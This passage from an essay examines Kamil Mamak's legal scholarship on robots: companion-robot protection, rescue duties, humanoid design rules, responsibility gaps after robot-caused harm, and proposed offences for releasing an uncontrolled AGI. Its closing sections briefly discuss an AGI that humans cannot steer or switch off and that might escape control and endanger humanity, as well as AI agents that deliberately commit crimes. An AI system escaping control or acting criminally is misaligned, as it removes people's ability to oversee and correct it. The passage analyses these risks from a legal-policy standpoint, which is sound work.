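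Sweeney would rather treat the attack as a hate crime, if people who love robots become a minority in need of protection. In her version of the story, Tristan destroys Otto because he is disgusted that Inga loves a machine. The crime is against Inga, and Otto gets no rights, which brings Sweeney closer to Mamak than her criticism suggests. But her solution works only if the attacker is prejudiced against people who love robots. Mamak's guest simply "starts to misbehave", and a drunk guest or a jealous former boyfriend could do the same damage without that prejudice. She would go further than Mamak, though, in letting the law punish "robot lover" as hate speech when someone uses it as a slur.

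Her other proposal is that society should recognise Inga's grief. If Tristan merely offers to buy her a newer model after an accident, he adds to her suffering by treating the loss as trivial. Psychologists call this disenfranchised grief, and Sweeney cites gay people whose families ignored their bereavement and pet owners whose friends made light of the animal's death. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* supports her, reporting that users who lose an artificial partner already describe grief comparable to bereavement and get little social recognition for it. Recognition would reach more people than the crime Mamak proposes because it would help after accidents and company decisions as well as attacks, but it would not answer Inga's complaint that the guest has got away with what he did.

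In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) argues against letting people marry AI companions, because a relationship that depends on company policy and continued payments is more like a subscription than a marriage. But she wants targeted legal protections for people in intimate relationships with AI. Her position is compatible with Mamak's proposal, which would give Inga a remedy against her guest without making her Otto's wife.

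### Whom to save

Tiên's choice on the beach resembles one Mamak had already examined in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*. He asks what each of the main approaches to moral status implies when a rescuer can save either a robot or a human.

Under the approach based on properties, the choice between a human and a robot depends on what the robot is like. A human comes before a robot with the intelligence of an insect. If the robot is roughly our equal, preferring the human because of what the robot is made of looks like discrimination. If it surpasses us in the properties that matter, Mamak does not rule out giving it priority. The Kantian view favours the human because only the human has moral status. The relational approach probably does too, since it starts from human relations, but Coeckelbergh has said that this starting point concerns knowledge and not necessarily moral priority. Environmental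 ethics does not settle the question either. When a worker at Cincinnati Zoo killed a gorilla in 2016 to protect a three-year-old who had fallen into its enclosure, environmental ethicists were not certain that he should have done so.

The legal answer is much clearer. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits killing in a few circumstances, such as defending a person from unlawful violence, but not to save an animal or a machine. Article 162 of the Polish Criminal Code goes further by requiring people to help. Anyone who fails to aid a person in immediate danger of death or grievous bodily harm faces up to three years in prison if they could have helped without exposing themselves or another person to such danger. The article exempts cases where helping requires a medical procedure or where professional help is promptly available.

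The exemption for danger covers only danger to people. Mamak gives the example of someone on fire beside a witness in an expensive coat, with nothing else at hand to smother the flames. The witness must use the coat, even though this will ruin it. On his reading, the same applies to a robot, so a rescuer must wreck one if that is the only way to reach someone.

Mamak distinguishes two ways in which a human-looking robot could lead a rescuer to let somebody die. The rescuer may know that he is looking at a robot and still be unable to bring himself to sacrifice it, in which case he commits the crime. Or he may mistake the robot for a human and believe that helping the victim would result in another person's death. He then lacks the required intent and is not guilty, though the victim still dies. Mamak also raises this risk as a practical objection to Danaher's ethical behaviourism, since a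 rescuer who treated everything that behaved like a human as a human could let a real human die.

Mamak describes "hesitation" as the crime, but Article 162 punishes a failure to help, so someone who hesitates briefly and then rescues the victim has done what the law requires.

### Would people really spare the robot?

Mamak bases his worry on a 2019 experiment by Sari Nijssen and colleagues, whom he at one point calls "Nielsen et al." Participants had to decide whether to sacrifice one individual, who was otherwise safe, to save a group of people from death or serious injury. The individual was a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. Participants were less likely to sacrifice a robot when they attributed feelings to it. According to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a summary from Radboud University, they also found the dilemma harder the more human they considered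 the robot.

Mamak calls these results alarming, but he gives neither the number of participants nor the share who spared the robot. "Less likely" is compatible with most people choosing to save the humans. The Outline made a similar complaint about press coverage, calling the headline "Robot saved, people take the hit" an overstatement. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so no real person was in danger.

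*What is the value of a robot life?* also links the reluctance to the researchers' description of the robots as conscious beings with thoughts, pain and emotions. Participants who accepted this description thought they were weighing the lives of several people against that of a creature with feelings. They may have chosen wrongly, but not simply because a human face fooled them. We can learn less from this result about robots like Otto, whose owners know that they feel nothing.

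### Two design rules, and a stricter one for war

Bryson would deal with the problem by not giving robots a deceptive appearance. Mamak thinks a general ban on human-looking robots is unrealistic and would sacrifice real benefits, for instance from companion and sex robots. He proposes two rules instead:

1. People should be able to tell a humanoid robot from a human at first glance, including from a distance. It might carry a light or have an object protruding from its head.
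2. Robots should signal to other machines, such as self-driving cars, that they are not human. People need not be able to perceive the signal.

The visible marking could be limited to places where mistakes endanger people, such as roads. A sex robot that stays at home would not need it, but Otto might have to wear a light on the way to a friend's house. The marking might be unnecessary for cars if their sensors could reliably distinguish a warm body from a machine.

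Both rules help only when people might confuse robots with humans. Nijssen's participants knew which individuals were robots, so they would have learned nothing new from a flashing light. For people who knowingly spare a robot, Mamak proposes only teaching the public that humans come first, however cute or human-like the robot is. Bryson's approach would do more to prevent this because it also aims to stop robots from attracting sympathy.

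Mamak comes closer to Bryson's view when he writes about war. In *Military robots should not look like a humans*, Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023) argue that armies should not use human-shaped robots at all. They wrote that no human-like robots were on the battlefield yet, but that it was reasonable to expect them. Their argument covers any robot that walks on two legs and is about as tall as a person, because a soldier might mistake it for a human from far away.

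In war, the main danger of confusion is that a soldier might shoot a human whom he takes for a robot, whereas on the road a driver might spare a robot that he takes for a human. Soldiers have little time to look closely, and a robot may be more dangerous at short range, so they have reason to fire early. Human-like robots could also give an excuse to a soldier who deliberately shot a civilian. Mamak and Kowalczewska compare him to a hunter who fires at what he honestly takes for a boar and kills a person. An honest mistake can remove the intent that a crime requires, and such a mistake is easier to fake when the robots look more human.

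Mamak and Kowalczewska also worry that soldiers will become attached to robots. Soldiers have held funerals for robots, and someone who is reluctant to abandon one may put comrades at risk. They acknowledge that changing the robots' shape would only reduce this danger, because people also become attached to robots that don't look human. They doubt that markings would be enough when soldiers must decide quickly and from a distance.

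### Inga's own choice

Suppose Inga's house is on fire, no firefighters are near enough to help, and she can rescue either Otto or an unconscious stranger, but not both. Article 162 requires her to rescue the stranger if she can do so without serious danger to herself. She knows that Otto is a robot, so she cannot plead a mistake. If she rescues Otto and leaves the stranger, she faces up to three years in prison. If Otto were a human husband, she could lawfully save him first, because helping the stranger would mean leaving another person to die. This result is consistent with Sweeney's view that love can justify saving one over the other only when the two are equals.

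Inga might argue that losing Otto would endanger her health. Article 156 of the Criminal Code counts permanent mental illness as grievous bodily harm, and Article 162 does not require people to expose themselves to such harm. A court would probably reject this argument, because even severe grief is not normally a permanent illness, and accepting the argument would excuse anyone sufficiently attached to a possession.

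Mamak's two proposals are therefore legally consistent. A guest may not destroy Otto out of malice, but Inga must give Otto up to save a life. The proposals fit less well psychologically because Mamak accepts, in defending the public ban, that criminal law can change what people believe about robots. If the law called robots like Otto domestic partners, Inga and others in her position might find it harder to leave them in a fire.

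## Who answers when a robot causes harm

Mamak's more recent work shifts from how people treat robots to the harm robots cause, which may have no obvious offender. As Radio Kraków explains in its report on his grant, a person is responsible only if he controlled his conduct and could foresee its effects. Polish law also punishes people who injure others unintentionally through carelessness, but only if they could have foreseen the injury.

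People may be unable to control or foresee what a learning machine does. Hakli and Mäkelä, two Helsinki philosophers who have since written with Mamak, note in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that programs often surprise their programmers after the learning phase. They think designers, owners and users seem to lack both the control and the foresight that responsibility requires. If such a machine hurts someone and no human meets these conditions, there is a responsibility gap, a term that goes back to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias.

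### A hypothetical case: the delivery robot

Suppose Ewa runs a restaurant in Kraków and leases a delivery robot that learns faster routes as it works. It has learned to pass close to a doorway where it has never encountered anyone. One evening Piotr steps out, and the robot hits him and breaks his hip.

Ewa, the user, typed in an address and pressed a button. She chose to send the robot out, but she didn't control how it took the corner and had no reason to expect the shortcut. The case against her would be stronger if the robot had warned her about a failing sensor and she had sent it anyway. Tatjana Hörnle (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, a survey of the field, says that a person who ignores a machine's warning and causes an accident may be liable. Hörnle wonders how much allowance courts will make for people's dislike of taking orders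 from machines.

The maker's engineers had more control, because they built the learning system and decided how much freedom to give it. If they saw the robot cutting corners in tests and sold it anyway, a prosecutor would have a good case. Thomas Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, thinks that ordinary human liability can deal with such cases if someone can identify the individual who was reckless or negligent. But if the tests were thorough, and the robot picked up the shortcut only after months on Ewa's street, no engineer would have foreseen it.

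One could reply that the engineers must have known that one of their robots would eventually hit somebody. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) cites Sætra's view that people who deploy systems they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to do so. Carmakers also know that people will die in their cars, but selling a car is not negligent for that reason alone, because society accepts the risk in return for transport. Hörnle likewise wants standards of care to reflect the benefits of robots. If society has accepted delivery robots on these terms, Piotr may simply have had an accident, and some alleged responsibility gaps are probably just accidents too.

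Prosecuting the manufacturer as a company might not help either. Brożek and Jakubiec (2017), in *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, write that Polish law allows this only if someone identifies the individual who committed the act on the company's behalf. Weigend would extend corporate liability to harm caused by robots, but only where people acting for the company were at least negligent. This could help if somebody had clearly been careless and nobody could say who, but not if everyone had been careful. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* defends prosecuting companies by arguing that a conviction affects the shareholders and officers behind them. But its title refers only to preventable harm, and it is not clear that anyone could have prevented Piotr's injury.

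The robot came closest to having control, since it steered itself, and it may even have calculated the chance of meeting someone at the door. But it did not understand that hurting Piotr would be wrong. In *Sztuczna inteligencja w ujęciu odpowiedzialności karnej*, a study of AI and criminal responsibility, Królikiewicz (2025) examines the main Polish theories of guilt and finds that none fits an AI system. Under the present code, only a human can commit a crime.

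Piotr may still get compensation through civil law or insurance, but he has no one to blame. Danaher, the philosopher who proposed ethical behaviourism, calls this a retribution gap. People want to punish a wrongdoer, but there is no one suitable to punish.

### Responding without blaming the robot

Mamak is working on an answer in ROBOCRIM, a five-year project for which the European Research Council has given him about 1.5 million euros. According to the official project description, CORDIS's *Rethinking criminal law for a robotic future*, he is asking how to rebuild the philosophical foundations of criminal law to make room for robots, whereas scholars usually ask how to fit robots into criminal law.

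Mamak's project has three work streams. One is about the status of robots in the philosophy of criminal law. Another develops a phenomenological account of criminal law, extending his method of starting from people's experience. In the third, he plans to design institutions for dealing with harm caused by robots and test them experimentally. These institutions would treat robots as "initiators of events" that require a response, rather than as agents who could be responsible for what they did. In Piotr's case, a court would start from the fact that a robot had broken a man's hip and decide what should happen next, without asking whether the robot was guilty.

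Criminal courts already respond to some acts without finding anyone guilty. A Polish court, for example, can send an insane killer to a psychiatric hospital if he is still dangerous. A court could similarly establish in public what the robot did, confirm that Piotr was not at fault, and keep the robot off the streets until its maker had fixed it. Królikiewicz describes Müslüm's proposed scale of sanctions for AI, which starts with reprogramming and rises through repairing damage to the public and temporary shutdown to permanent shutdown. Müslüm compares permanent shutdown to the death penalty, but a court could order any of these measures for safety without regarding the robot as an offender.

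A different response would try to influence the machine's own calculations. *‘Hard AI Crime’* (2024) deals with AI agents that intentionally do what would be a crime if a human did it, when no human is criminally responsible. A delivery robot that deliberately shoved Piotr aside to save time might be an example. The paper proposes deterring such agents, outside criminal law, by making them count sanctions against an action when deciding what to do. Hörnle doubts that deterrence transfers easily to robots, because its purpose is to stop people who know a rule from giving in to greed or emotion, whereas a robot needs to work out what the right conduct is.

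Mamak has not yet specified which measures he wants, what a prosecutor would have to prove, or who would bear the cost. If the court had Ewa's robot scrapped, its owner would lose valuable property without having done anything wrong. He also needs to explain why a criminal court should be involved. A product safety authority could investigate the collision and recall the robot, and it would probably have more technical knowledge than the court.

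The explanation presumably has to come from the phenomenological account. If Piotr and the people who saw the collision experience it as something the robot did to him, a recall notice may not seem enough. On the social network Bluesky, Mamak (2025) calls this account the intellectual core of the project. In June 2025, he presented a draft of it in Florence and gave a talk in Eindhoven on a theoretical response to the responsibility gap.

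### Do people want to punish machines?

Brożek and Jakubiec, who work at Mamak's university, accept that a parliament could declare machines legally responsible. They think the rule would remain "law in books" and never become "law in action", because people have to be able to understand the law that governs them. Criminal law relies on everyday psychology, which explains people's behaviour by their beliefs, intentions and choices, and Brożek and Jakubiec think machines do not fit it.

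Brożek and Jakubiec illustrate this with Mr Y, a likeable man whose hot-headed employer mistreats him. We feel sorry for him until we discover that he is an android and that algorithms produce all his reactions. They expect most people would then stop sympathising with him, and would blame him no more than they blame a falling stone. They do not regard corporate liability as a counterexample, because a corporation always has humans behind it.

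Mamak avoids Brożek and Jakubiec's conclusion by not making robots responsible, but their story of Mr Y is still a problem for his method. If people's experience of a robot changes once they know what it is, a law based on their first impression may not last. However, Brożek and Jakubiec have little evidence about adults. They cite research suggesting that children become less inclined to see robots as living agents as they grow older, and otherwise rely on the reader's reaction to the story.

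In a study that Mamak cites when defending his ban on public violence, Lima and colleagues had 3,315 adult US residents read about harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a four-point scale, apparently from 0 to 3, participants gave the machines an average of 1.42 for deserved punishment and only 0.54 for awareness of their actions. Humans averaged 2.41 for punishment and 1.92 for awareness. Brożek and Jakubiec would not have predicted these results.

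But the participants generally did not believe that punishing a machine would deter it or satisfy the need for retribution, and a significant number did not want machines punished at all. They also opposed giving machines the assets and physical independence that would make legal punishment possible. This supports Brożek and Jakubiec after all, since people who see little point in punishing machines might well ignore a law that provided for it.

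The results are more encouraging for Mamak's kind of response. On average, participants thought that machines could learn from their wrongful actions, so an order to correct the robot might make sense to them. It is less clear that they would want a criminal court to issue it. They also held the people and companies behind the machines responsible, and Lima and colleagues ask whether punishing a manufacturer might reduce the desire to punish its machine. Participants' desire to punish robots did not differ significantly from their desire to punish AI programs without bodies. This is awkward for a project centred on robots, though the participants only read short texts that did not describe the robots' appearance.

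A public desire for punishment does not by itself justify punishment. In 1916 people in Tennessee hanged an elephant called Mary for killing her trainer, and the European Review of Books reports that more than 2,500 others watched. Mamak's approach would improve on this only if it gave the public something more useful than a spectacle.

Hörnle suggests that a court might one day formally blame a robot that could understand norms, explain its choices and adjust its behaviour. The court would impose no further punishment, but the victim would hear officially that he had been wronged. She acknowledges that the public might find this pointless or even a travesty, and says that researchers would have to find out whether they did. On Mamak's approach the court would not need to address the robot at all, so nobody would have to pretend that it understood. The proceedings might then resemble an English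 coroner's inquest, which establishes how someone died without convicting anybody. People take inquests seriously even though they are not criminal trials.

### Which machines would the law cover?

Any new procedure for robots has to specify which machines it covers. In "Robot Kingdom", Mamak and colleagues propose treating robots as members of a kingdom, like the animal kingdom, instead of trying to define the word "robot". Mamak says this approach is clearer and more flexible, and saves time in debates about robotics.

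Lawmakers already do something similar with animals. The Polish animal protection statute covers vertebrates, so courts can apply it without a theory of what an animal is. Parliament could write one set of rules for delivery robots and another for surgical robots. Separate rules would fit Hörnle's point that surgical robots and self-driving cars need tighter regulation than robot vacuum cleaners.

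The kingdom still needs a boundary, because if an automatic gate had crushed Piotr's foot, someone would have to decide whether the gate was a robot. But a vague boundary would matter less here than in a criminal statute if the procedure punished nobody and only decided what to do with a machine.

### Guilty, but less

Mamak, Mäkelä and Hakli also gave a talk, "Guilty, but less", at an Oxford workshop in July 2025 on how working with AI and robots affects human criminal responsibility. To see why guilt might be reduced, suppose Ewa's employee Jan watches six robots on a screen and can stop any of them. The software marks the path past Piotr's doorway as clear, and Jan lets the robot go on. He could have looked more carefully, but he relied on a system that his employer had told him to trust. A court might reasonably convict him but give him a lighter sentence than someone who had steered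 the robot into Piotr by hand.

Surgeons may have an even better claim to leniency. According to Hörnle's summary, Janneke de Snaijer concludes that Swiss law requires surgeons to use new technology but holds them unreasonably accountable for their robots.

Machines can also make people guiltier. A driver who continues after his car warns him that he is tired knows more about the danger than a tired driver who gets no warning. So it matters whether the machine misled or informed the human. A general rule of reduced guilt would also give employers a reason to involve machines in risky decisions to reduce their own guilt. Bryson and her co-authors similarly worry that making machines legal persons could shield humans from liability they deserve.

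Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers cases where humans carry out tasks for AI agents. He thinks these workers' liability probably depends on what they know. A courier who delivered a stolen passport for an AI agent, thinking it was an ordinary letter, would be innocent. If no human had planned the theft, there might be nobody to convict.

In November 2025 Mamak gave a talk in Sendai, Japan, on whether robot design could help reduce the risks of responsibility gaps. Design could help in Jan's case: if the robot recorded what its sensors detected and what it showed Jan, a court could tell whether he had ignored a danger or never had a chance to see it. Lima and colleagues warn that machines that seem aware may provoke harsher moral judgments. Making robots look less human might therefore reduce the demand for punishment, as well as the confusion that Mamak's earlier design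 rules address.

### AGI crimes

In *AGI crimes?* (2024), Mamak turns from machines with bodies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. Some researchers fear that an AGI beyond human control could wipe out humanity. Because the danger is global, people tend to look first for an international solution. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), for instance, recommends studying the International Criminal Court as a model for enforcing a future treaty. Mamak argues that countries should also use their own criminal laws, which could complement other measures and speed them up.

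He proposes three offences, which Królikiewicz sets out in Polish:

1. Intentionally introducing an uncontrolled AGI.
2. Doing so unintentionally.
3. Preparing to commit the first offence.

Mamak proposes making it a crime to introduce an uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is uncontrolled if people cannot influence the direction of its actions or cannot switch it off. "Introducing" it covers anything that leads to it acting out of control, whether a programmer's work or a director's decision to launch it. Building an AGI would remain lawful, but before starting it, its developers would have to make sure that humans could always control it. Mamak does not specify the penalties.

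The offences would apply before the AGI had harmed anyone, which makes sense because the feared disaster might leave no court to hold a trial. They would also avoid the responsibility gap, because a person commits the crime by releasing the AGI, whatever it does afterwards. A similar rule for delivery robots would punish a maker for selling one that nobody could stop.

Few developers would release an uncontrolled AGI on purpose. Most would believe that their safeguards worked, so the second offence would probably matter most, but it would apply only once the safeguards had failed. The third would not cover the period before that, because in Polish law a person prepares for a crime only if he acts in order to commit it, and a company that rushed towards AGI with poor safeguards would still be hoping to keep control. Parliament could instead punish launching an AGI without specified safety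 tests, which a prosecutor could prove without waiting for the AGI to escape. Królikiewicz reports that the law professor Ryan Abbott has suggested similar offences for failing to test, monitor or supervise AI properly.

Direct criticism of Mamak's work on harm caused by machines is hard to find. Królikiewicz welcomes his three offences because they might deter people and allow courts to punish those who plan to work on malicious AGI. She is warier of new negligence offences like Abbott's, since almost any software carries some risk and the threat of punishment could discourage innovation. She does not explain why the same worry would not apply to Mamak's second offence, though that offence is much narrower because it covers only AGI.

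Hörnle's survey raises a more general challenge, because she expects criminal law to do little to control new technology. The rules need constant technical updating, and national laws fit poorly with products sold around the world. She would rather license self-learning robots strictly and compensate victims than punish people merely for developing and selling such machines. That seems right for Ewa's robot, since money can at least pay for Piotr's treatment and lost wages. Compensation would be useless after a catastrophe caused by AGI, so Mamak has a better case for criminal law there. But a licensing authority could refuse permission before the launch, while a criminal court would normally act only afterwards.
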